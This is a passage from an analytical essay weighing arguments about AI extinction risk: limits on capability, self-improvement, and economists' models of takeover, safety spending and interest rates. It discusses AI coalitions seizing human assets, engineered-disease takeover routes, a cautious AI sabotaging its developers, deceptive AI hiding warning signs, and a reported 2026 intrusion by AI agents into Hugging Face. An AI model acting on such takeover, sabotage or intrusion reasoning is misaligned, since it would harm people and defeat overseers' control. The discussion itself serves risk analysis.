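Alongside his view of intelligence, Pinker had doubts about how far language models would improve, and those doubts can be checked. Alexander collected statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 debate began with errors that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had gotten GPT-3 to make. One problem it got wrong involved adding a trophy to a table that already had two.

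| Date | Pinker's view | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI would not get much more intelligent than it was around GPT-2 (Alexander's reading) | GPT-3 and its successors improved at a wide range of tasks |
| June 2022 | He doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders | GPT-4 could count the trophies |
| June 2022 | Nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show off the program | OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and both uses became common |
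| February 2023 | Models could not tell that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted progress would be exponential | In 2025 METR found that the length of software tasks models could finish had doubled about every seven months |

Pinker was more careful than this list suggests. His answer in 2022 on whether larger models would stop blundering was "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He also admitted that recent models had refuted his intuitions, and said that even a model without those blunders would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence. But he doubted that larger models would stop blundering because he thought they lacked an internal model of the world, which huge training sets could at best compensate for, and this led him to expect too little of them.

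Other outsiders made similar mistakes. City Journal, in an article against AI regulation, declared that progress was "slowing, not accelerating". Kelly's trade-offs have not stopped a single model from translating, programming and proving theorems. Aaronson did better. He said in 2022 that the world would know much more by the end of the decade, and gave original mathematical proofs as one thing to watch for. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem met that test with years to spare. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

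Performance on ordinary professional work has also risen quickly, from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Pinker's view looks better when the work is hard to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and is about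 as close as anyone has come to a general factor for AI.

Newer models are not better at everything. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

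So premise 1 is not yet true, and a single score is a poor guide to what a model can do. But "smarter than humans" is still a meaningful description, and the gap between AI and humans has been closing quickly. Kelly asked in 2017 why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. Biology makes that unlikely, since a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre faces neither limit. Alexander is right that nobody has a good argument for a ceiling at the human level. This doesn't establish where the ceiling is or how soon AI will reach it.

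### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted in 2022 that he could not define superintelligence, so he gave the example of a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain a thousand times faster. He argued that if it had the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If simulations of other great minds were added, with thousands of copies of each all working together, most people would call the result superintelligent. If such a thing is possible in principle, Aaronson argued, whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

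Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He said that Einstein was weak on quantum mechanics and thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and that a faster Einstein would produce the same bad political advice in seconds. Pinker also argued that knowing where to look matters more than speed, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example, because a simulated Einstein would know where to look as well as the real one did.

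Aaronson has the better argument there, but Pinker's next point is stronger. Scientists need particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which take time however fast anyone thinks. Kelly calls the failure to see this "thinkism". If researchers in a field spend half their time thinking and half on experiments, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the speed of research. If thinking takes 90% of the time, research goes about ten times faster, and at 99% it goes about 91 times faster. This may be part of why AI has done so strikingly well in mathematics, where there is usually no experiment to wait for.

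The calculation assumes that a better thinker needs as many experiments as a worse one. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's readers, argued that the theory behind special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published. If he is right, physicists had the data they needed for four decades but lacked an idea. No one knows how much research is held up this way, and it surely differs from field to field. Pinker is right that thinking a thousand times faster would not make science advance a thousand times faster, but science advancing ten times faster would still be an enormous change.

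### Can intelligence build on itself?

Recursive self-improvement could make the speed of thought matter more, because each gain would help to produce the next. Ted Chiang argues against this in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), where he compares I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine to St Anselm's proof of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine, then reasoned that such a being must exist, since existing is greater than not existing. The comparison is partly fair, because Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at everything, including designing machines, and no definition can show that such a machine will exist. But if one did exist, it would be able to design others.

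Chiang thinks people have already improved themselves recursively, but as a civilisation rather than as individuals. They invented tools for thought, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, which helped them invent better ones. The blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) mentions Mark Twain's story of a Connecticut engineer who lands in King Arthur's court and passes for a magician. The engineer knows more science than Merlin but isn't necessarily smarter. Chiang's account fits human history well, but it is less reassuring about AI than he intends, because thousands of copies of a model that share their results are more like a small civilisation than one person trying to raise his own I.Q.

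Whether self-improvement takes off depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. If each adds 10% more than the one before, the total reaches about 159 after ten rounds and grows without limit.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. Ideas usually get harder to find. By one estimate, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on that research. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on the 2022 debate, made a similar point about language models. Training costs were growing with the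 square of a model's size, so a model 100 times bigger cost 10,000 times as much to train.

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The following month, the lab's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Economists have tried to estimate what such gains would do to growth, but nobody has measured well enough how fast the returns are falling.

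### From intelligence to power

Hanania, who calls himself "a complete novice" on AI, argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that an AI could be far better than people at science and still fail to take over the world. He thinks extra intelligence is useless for most problems because they are either too easy or too hard. Anyone above a fairly low level of intelligence can understand that 5 × 5 = 25, and being smarter doesn't help. At the other extreme, he thinks no amount of intelligence will persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for Kansas City.

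Hanania puts conquering the world among the problems that are too hard. A computer can master chess by playing against itself because a simulated game is a real game, but it can only roughly model a society, which gets complicated very fast as it grows. Doubling a party from three people to six, for example, raises the number of pairs from three to 15. To check its model against reality, the machine would need the control over people that it was trying to gain. It could instead start small and improvise, but Hanania expects each step to be harder than the last. Outwitting a few engineers does not guarantee success against a government, and delay gives people time to build other AIs to oppose it. He concludes that a clever enough paper-clip machine might recognize these difficulties and settle for making its company more efficient.

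Hanania reports that his readers' main reply was that killing people is easier than controlling them. To get people out of the way, an AI would not need to win elections or understand Appalachian voters. One reader imagined an engineered disease that kills everyone it infects. Somebody would still have to make and spread the disease, but some of the physical obstacles would be smaller. Another reader pointed out that covid vaccines took about a weekend to design and eight months to test, so designing them instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Most of that testing checked that the vaccines were safe and effective. An attacker might also need to test whether a weapon works, but would not need to show that it is safe.

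Diminishing returns also matter less in a contest. If nobody can predict politics more than a month ahead, an AI's opponents can't either, and a small advantage may be enough. The AI also wouldn't need to be better than people at everything. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on the Pinker debate, said that a system could be a serious threat without being able to write novels or make careful political calculations. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and months later Epoch found that the best models could not match its own staff.

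Still, Hanania and Pinker have a stronger argument about power than about capability. Intelligence alone does not give an AI control of laboratories, factories or armies, and rivals with their own AI could resist. How much these obstacles protect people depends largely on what people allow. In Aaronson's example, the simulated geniuses need no robots, because humans willingly carry out their ideas. Similarly, people who find an AI's advice useful could give it money, equipment and authority.

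## What do economists' models say about AI and extinction?

Economists have long studied what happens when people give money and authority to workers, firms and governments, and several have applied the same tools to AI, with widely differing conclusions. Robin Hanson expects machines to take over the world from humans, but gradually and mostly within the law. Joshua Gans thinks a dangerous machine might choose to stay weak. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to do little for productivity in the near term, which would make a rapid takeover unlikely. Charles Jones has calculated how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

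### AIs as heirs who obey the law

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that a sudden AI takeover is unlikely because innovation has mostly come in small steps, even when it was fast, as in the industrial revolution. In the scenario he doubts, one AI finds a vastly better way to improve itself, becomes an independent agent and radically changes its goals, while its owners notice nothing. He puts the chance of this well below 1%, because it requires so many things that have been rare. That figure may be too low if these rare things tend to occur together. For example, a method that let an AI improve itself quickly would probably also make it better at many tasks.

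Hanson expects something closer to ordinary capitalism, in which many organisations supply many AIs, and competition and the law push each one to make its AIs behave well. When an AI misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its maker and its customers, so they have good reason to test it. The near tie between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models in November 2026 fits his expectation of close competition. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because the victim was an outside company. Hanson would extend liability law to such cases and perhaps require developers to carry insurance.

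Hanson is less reassuring about the long run. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that its rulers will probably not be much like us. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and objects to treating them as a hostile group to dominate. He thinks their share of the world's wealth could rise gradually if they are more patient or more productive than people.

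This could happen without any theft. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After about 70 years, the AIs own half. People are nearly eight times as rich as when they started, but their share of the world's wealth is shrinking toward a negligible amount.

Hanson finds this tolerable if AIs earn their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic, agrees with him about much of what could happen but thinks it would be bad. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control by becoming economically obsolete and politically marginalised, even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen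 to them. If the loss of control is permanent and severe, it counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody breaks a law.

### Why would the strong respect property?

Models of labour and trade usually assume that owners keep what they own. The theory of comparative advantage, for example, shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one saves time by leaving some tasks to the other. But the weaker party may still earn too little to live on, and the theory leaves out cases where the stronger party takes the weaker one's land.

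Hanson has an answer to this objection, which AI safety researchers press more than any other. He accepts that a coalition of AIs might seize human assets in what he calls a "grabby" revolution, and that most people might then die. But he says economists don't think altruism is the main thing that stops humans from doing the same to each other. Working adults could kill all retirees and take their savings, for example, but they are deterred by punishment and by the fear that a second revolution would target them.

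How well deterrence works depends on who is stronger. Suppose a coalition of AIs earns 5 a year by trading with people and could earn 8 a year by seizing their land and energy, after a one-off cost of 20 for the fight. Over ten years, trade brings in 50 and a successful seizure brings in 80 − 20 = 60. If the seizure has a one in five chance of failing and leaving the coalition with no income, its expected value falls to 0.8 × 80 − 20 = 44, and trade is better. Trade and seizure are worth the same when the chance of failure is one in eight. Deterrence therefore depends on whether people, or other AIs, can keep that chance high enough as the coalition grows more capable.

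Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under today's law humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI that cannot own anything or enforce a contract has little to lose from a fight. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. Guive Assadi goes further in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) and treats property rights as a stable system of coordination that AIs could share with people. If AIs need secure property to deal with each other, robbing humans would put a system useful to them at risk.

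But AIs could keep that system for themselves and leave humans out of it. European settlers had elaborate property law and still took land from people whom that law did not protect. The retirees in Hanson's argument are also safer than humans would be among AIs, because workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI has no such reason to protect humans. These proposals give a capable AI more reason to remain peaceful, but they still need somebody strong enough to punish it if it doesn't.

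### The paper-clip machine's own control problem

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, drops the assumption of secure property in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He places Bostrom's paper-clip machine in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The machine starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If each extra bit of strength takes fewer resources to gain than it lets the machine seize, the machine keeps adding strength until it can rob everyone, so the model can produce Bostrom's catastrophe.

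Gans then adds two assumptions about self-improvement. An AI can improve only by switching on another AI with a specialised goal, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. The paper-clip machine now faces the same problem as its makers, because a power-seeking AI would have a different goal and would be strong enough to take everything its creator owned. The machine would be left with no paper clips, so it never switches that AI on. It can safely switch on a research AI, which would be too weak to take its resources. The machine therefore has to get its resources by trade, and Gans concludes that people cannot end up worse off.

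Gans's argument is ingenious, partly because it uses instrumental convergence to argue against self-improvement. The machine protects its goal by refusing to build a stronger machine. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) also questions the assumption that capable AIs would naturally try to improve themselves. But anyone who takes comfort from Gans's argument has to accept that alignment is extremely hard, since the argument works only if even a superintelligence can't give another AI the goal it wants.

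Gans considers an obvious solution, giving the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He replies that the AI could never be certain that it had seized enough or that its creator would not need it again, so it might keep seizing more. He has no such reply for a machine that rewrites itself while keeping its original goal. That machine would still cause the catastrophe, and he says his paper cannot settle whether one is possible.

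In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong objected that a machine already contains its own goal and could copy it, which is easier than turning human values into code. Another contributor replied that the code for a goal may not be in a separate part that can be removed and reused. Today's language models support that reply, because nobody, including the model itself, can identify where its goals are written.

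The other objection is that the machine doesn't need to be sure of success. Suppose it can either make a million paper clips in its factory or build a stronger successor, which has a one in a thousand chance of keeping the machine's goal and would then make a trillion. Building the successor would yield a billion paper clips on average, a thousand times as many as the factory would make, so a machine that maximizes expected paper clips would build it. Gans avoids this conclusion by assuming that the successor returns nothing.

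A more practical difficulty is that companies, not the models, decide whether to build the next model. A cautious AI could prevent a stronger one only by persuading its developers or sabotaging their work, and sabotage would be a loss of control. Gans doesn't consider the matter closed, and in *AI and the paperclip problem*, his VoxEU version for general readers, he says the greater danger may be a person who deliberately gives an AI the goal of gaining power.

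### A small number for productivity

Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimates how much AI will add over the coming decade to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. He expects AI to affect tasks that make up about 4.6% of the economy and to cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. He multiplies the two figures to get a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If he is right, AI in the early 2030s will be a useful office tool, and talk of machines running the economy will look premature.

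The method multiplies its inputs, so four times as many affected tasks and twice the savings would make the gain eight times as large. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion: they expect AI to add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four channels by which Acemoglu thinks AI can raise productivity and examines why he differs so much from other economists.

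Official figures so far support Acemoglu's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appeared small. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes.

But AI became far more capable over the same period. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, citing the Navier–Stokes solution. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, an AI could be superhuman for years before it had much visible effect on national accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not depend on faster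 GDP growth. Slow growth would delay AIs running most factories and farms, which matters for takeovers that need physical resources, but it would offer little protection against an AI that works through computer networks or gets people to act for it.

Acemoglu's later writing relies less on the size of the economic effect. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions that Acemoglu posted that autumn, with Gans's replies. Acemoglu wrote that AI labs may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", because even insects pursue goals without supervision. He also thinks current models obviously do things misaligned with human objectives, but he asks whose objectives they should serve. He therefore accepts much of premise 2 but doubts premise 1.

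### What economists expect when someone asks them

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the public. They paid the economists $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region.

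Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if progress was rapid. The median AI expert expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario.

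People disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. This supports economists who say technologists underestimate delays and bottlenecks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the assumptions. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

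| Economists | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity growth from AI over ten years | Under 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity growth from AI | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |
| Karger and colleagues | US growth in the late 2040s, median economist | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues | The same, after rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas | Growth in the next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% a year |
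| Korinek and colleagues | US growth by 2030, extreme scenario | 15% a year |

A median forecast of 2.5% growth is compatible with some risk of extinction, because adding a 5% chance of extinction at the bottom of the range barely moves the median. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that some economists named existential risk from AI among the extreme outcomes that could affect growth. The survey closed before an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so its 14% figure for rapid progress may already be out of date.

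### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year society uses it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long society should keep using it. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off between higher consumption and the risk of extinction.

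To compare deaths with dollars, he needs a value for a year of life. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. An average American consumed about $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth roughly six years of consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, one more year of AI brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%, so society should keep using it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

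A person gets value *u*(*c*) from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more. A year of life is worth *v* = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*) in units of yearly consumption. With growth *g* and yearly risk *δ*, society should continue until *δv* reaches *g*, which happens when *v* = *g*/*δ*. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

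As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. How soon *v* climbs from six to ten therefore depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*.

| *γ* | Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
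|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | One quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | One eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

So people who agree about the growth and the danger could still disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction or only a 2% chance, solely because they disagree about how much happier a rich person becomes by getting richer. Jones finds the results for *γ* = 1 unappealing when he pushes them further, and he notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

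He also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption adds surprisingly little, because a year of life today scores 6 on the model's scale and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, the gamble is worth taking only when the risk is below one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

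Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The largest one-time risk worth taking then rises steeply:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
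| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra wealth is worth less to people the richer they get, but extra years of life count in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, treated as a one-time risk of exactly 10%, is too high for anyone with a *γ* of 2 or 3 if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable to the same people if AI doubles lifespans.

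Many existential-risk scholars would object that this treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths. For each person in Jones's model, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of a random 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. Giving more weight to the future can make his model either more or less cautious. With *γ* at 2 and very little discounting of the future, the acceptable extinction risk from a singularity falls to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. It rises to 91.2% if they double, because all later generations would live longer too.

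That last figure holds only if the choice is between using the AI now and never using it. If a delay could make it safer, people could have most of the benefit at a lower risk, and a short wait would give up very little of a very long future. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden adds pauses to the model and finds that they weaken the case for accepting high risks. Jones himself says waiting may be best while the risk is still falling.

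### The price of a 1% risk

Jones later turned from whether to build AI to how much to spend on making it safer (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025). If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the average annual income in the United States of about $85,000 per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

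How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce the risk, which Jones has to guess. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% a year. When Jones ran the model ten million times with different values, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs.

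These figures all leave out future generations. Counting just one, as large as today's population, raises the main result to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley argue similarly that, for catastrophes in general, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments now do. This answers critics who think the case for action depends on the welfare of trillions of unborn people.

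A sceptic can still use the same model to defend spending nothing, which was the best choice in a third of the runs. By Jones's approximate formula, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero once the risk falls below about one in 300. Pinker would presumably put the risk lower than that. Jones's calculation cannot show that Pinker is wrong, because Jones takes the size of the risk from other sources, including a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

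Pessimists can also conclude that the best amount to spend on safety is zero. If safety spending were five times less effective than Jones assumes, none of it would be worthwhile in his main case, even though the danger would be just as great. Hubinger admits that nobody yet has a plan to align a superintelligence, so this is a serious possibility. People would then have to reduce the risk by building such systems later or not at all.

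Jones's calculations also describe what would be best for society, but the companies making the decisions would keep much of the profit and bear only a small part of the harm. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research. Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, argues that a well-meaning developer may not be enough. In his model, a company whose funders care more about safety than profit still cannot minimise the harm from products that its for-profit rivals release.

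## If catastrophe is likely, why do markets not show it?

Jones takes the size of the risk from surveys, but financial markets might also provide an estimate. Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so they have good reason to weigh the evidence on AI. If informed people expected extinction or explosive growth within a decade or two, they should be trading on that belief, and prices should have moved. Tyler Cowen has made this objection for years. In 2023 he also made a separate argument about how little anyone can foresee.

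### Worried people buy AI shares

Cowen likes to ask people who fear AI whether they are short the market, that is, betting that prices will fall. Many reply that nobody can short the apocalypse. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he answers that prices should start to fall as signs of trouble appear, so a pessimist could profit before the end and send the money to Somalia. At a conference in Berkeley, several people told him that a deceptive AI would give no such warning. Cowen thought this weakened their position: "They are predicting that their own ideas will not spread any further." He asks why anyone should be persuaded now if twenty more years of evidence won't persuade a single extra investor.

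In September 2026 Cowen challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Two days after Coxon's resignation, the political writer Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the investment advice he gets from such people is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this could kill everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. Their main opponents in the market are people who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that their advice looks so much like an optimist's.

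A risk of sudden extinction should not affect how investors choose between any two investments that pay out on the same date, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that if humanity survives the next ten years, $100 of AI shares will be worth $300 on average and $100 in a savings account will be worth $130. Now add a one in ten chance of extinction, which would make both worthless. The average payoffs fall to $270 and $117, but the shares still pay 2.3 times as much as the savings. The ratio would be the same if the chance of extinction were one in two.

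Cowen's point about warning signs still applies if the end is not sudden, but shorting the market would be an expensive way to act on it. Suppose a pessimist sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, and otherwise expects share prices to rise by 10% a year. She thinks half of that risk comes from scenarios that begin with a crash in share prices to half their current level. If she shorts $100 of shares, she has a 90% chance of losing $61 because no disaster happens, and a 5% chance of gaining $50 because the crash comes first. On average she loses about $52. Her views could also spread without pushing prices down, because someone newly convinced that AI will be extremely powerful has a reason to buy AI shares.

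Some investors bet heavily on their views about AI. According to Cowen, the AI-oriented hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

In *Wednesday assorted links* on 16 September, Cowen (2026) linked to a better objection, a post on X about bonds. According to the post, if the only possible outcomes were ruin and an enormous boom, nobody would lend at 5%, and interest rates "would go to the moon". The risk of extinction applies equally to any two assets, so it doesn't affect which one an investor chooses, but it does affect whether she saves at all. Interest rates are therefore a better place than share prices to look for signs that investors see a risk of extinction.

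### What a 3% risk would do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, had worked out the bond argument more than three years earlier. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Their argument rests on a standard relation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the growth of consumption. As in Jones's model, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

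Each term is a reason to want money now rather than later. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has little reason to save for then, and might prefer to borrow. Someone who may be dead in twenty years has little reason to save either. When many people feel this way, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract lenders. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, the rule gives these rates:

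| What investors expect | Impatience | Extinction risk | *γ* × growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

A 3% yearly risk of catastrophe compounds to 26% over ten years and 60% over thirty. If investors believed in a risk that large, they would demand higher interest rates, and long-term bonds would sell for much less. A promise to pay $100 in thirty years sells for $41 when the interest rate is 3% and $17 when it is 6%.

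Chow and his co-authors pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that either advanced AI was further off than many researchers thought or the market was badly wrong. They considered the efficient market hypothesis a reasonable starting point and concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. They also put a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a standard growth model, which implied substantially higher rates than the market's.

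Their ten-year window runs until early 2033, and so far neither explosive growth nor extinction has proved the market wrong. But AI has become much more capable since the window opened, and in March 2026 Halperin was still being asked why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

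The argument became a full paper in November 2023. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow and his co-authors define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. Some earlier studies had found little connection between growth and real interest rates, so they collected new evidence from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and from professional forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. They considered share prices a poor guide, partly because aligned AI would raise company profits while unaligned AI would make shares less valuable.

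In the middle rows of the table, a 3% yearly risk of extinction produces the same interest rate as a rise in growth from 2% to 5%. Low rates are therefore evidence against both expectations, but the three accept that high rates would not show whether investors expected a boom or extinction.

Low rates are also weaker evidence than the rule suggests, because the rule leaves out some reasons people save. A June 2026 version of the paper allows for uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution and so pushes rates down. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since people may get new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects a drug in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to her life has a strong reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be.

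The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. If something like this is happening, low rates would not show that investors doubt transformative AI is coming.

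### How bonds moved when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore examines how US government bond yields, the returns investors earn by lending to the government, change around the release of new models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

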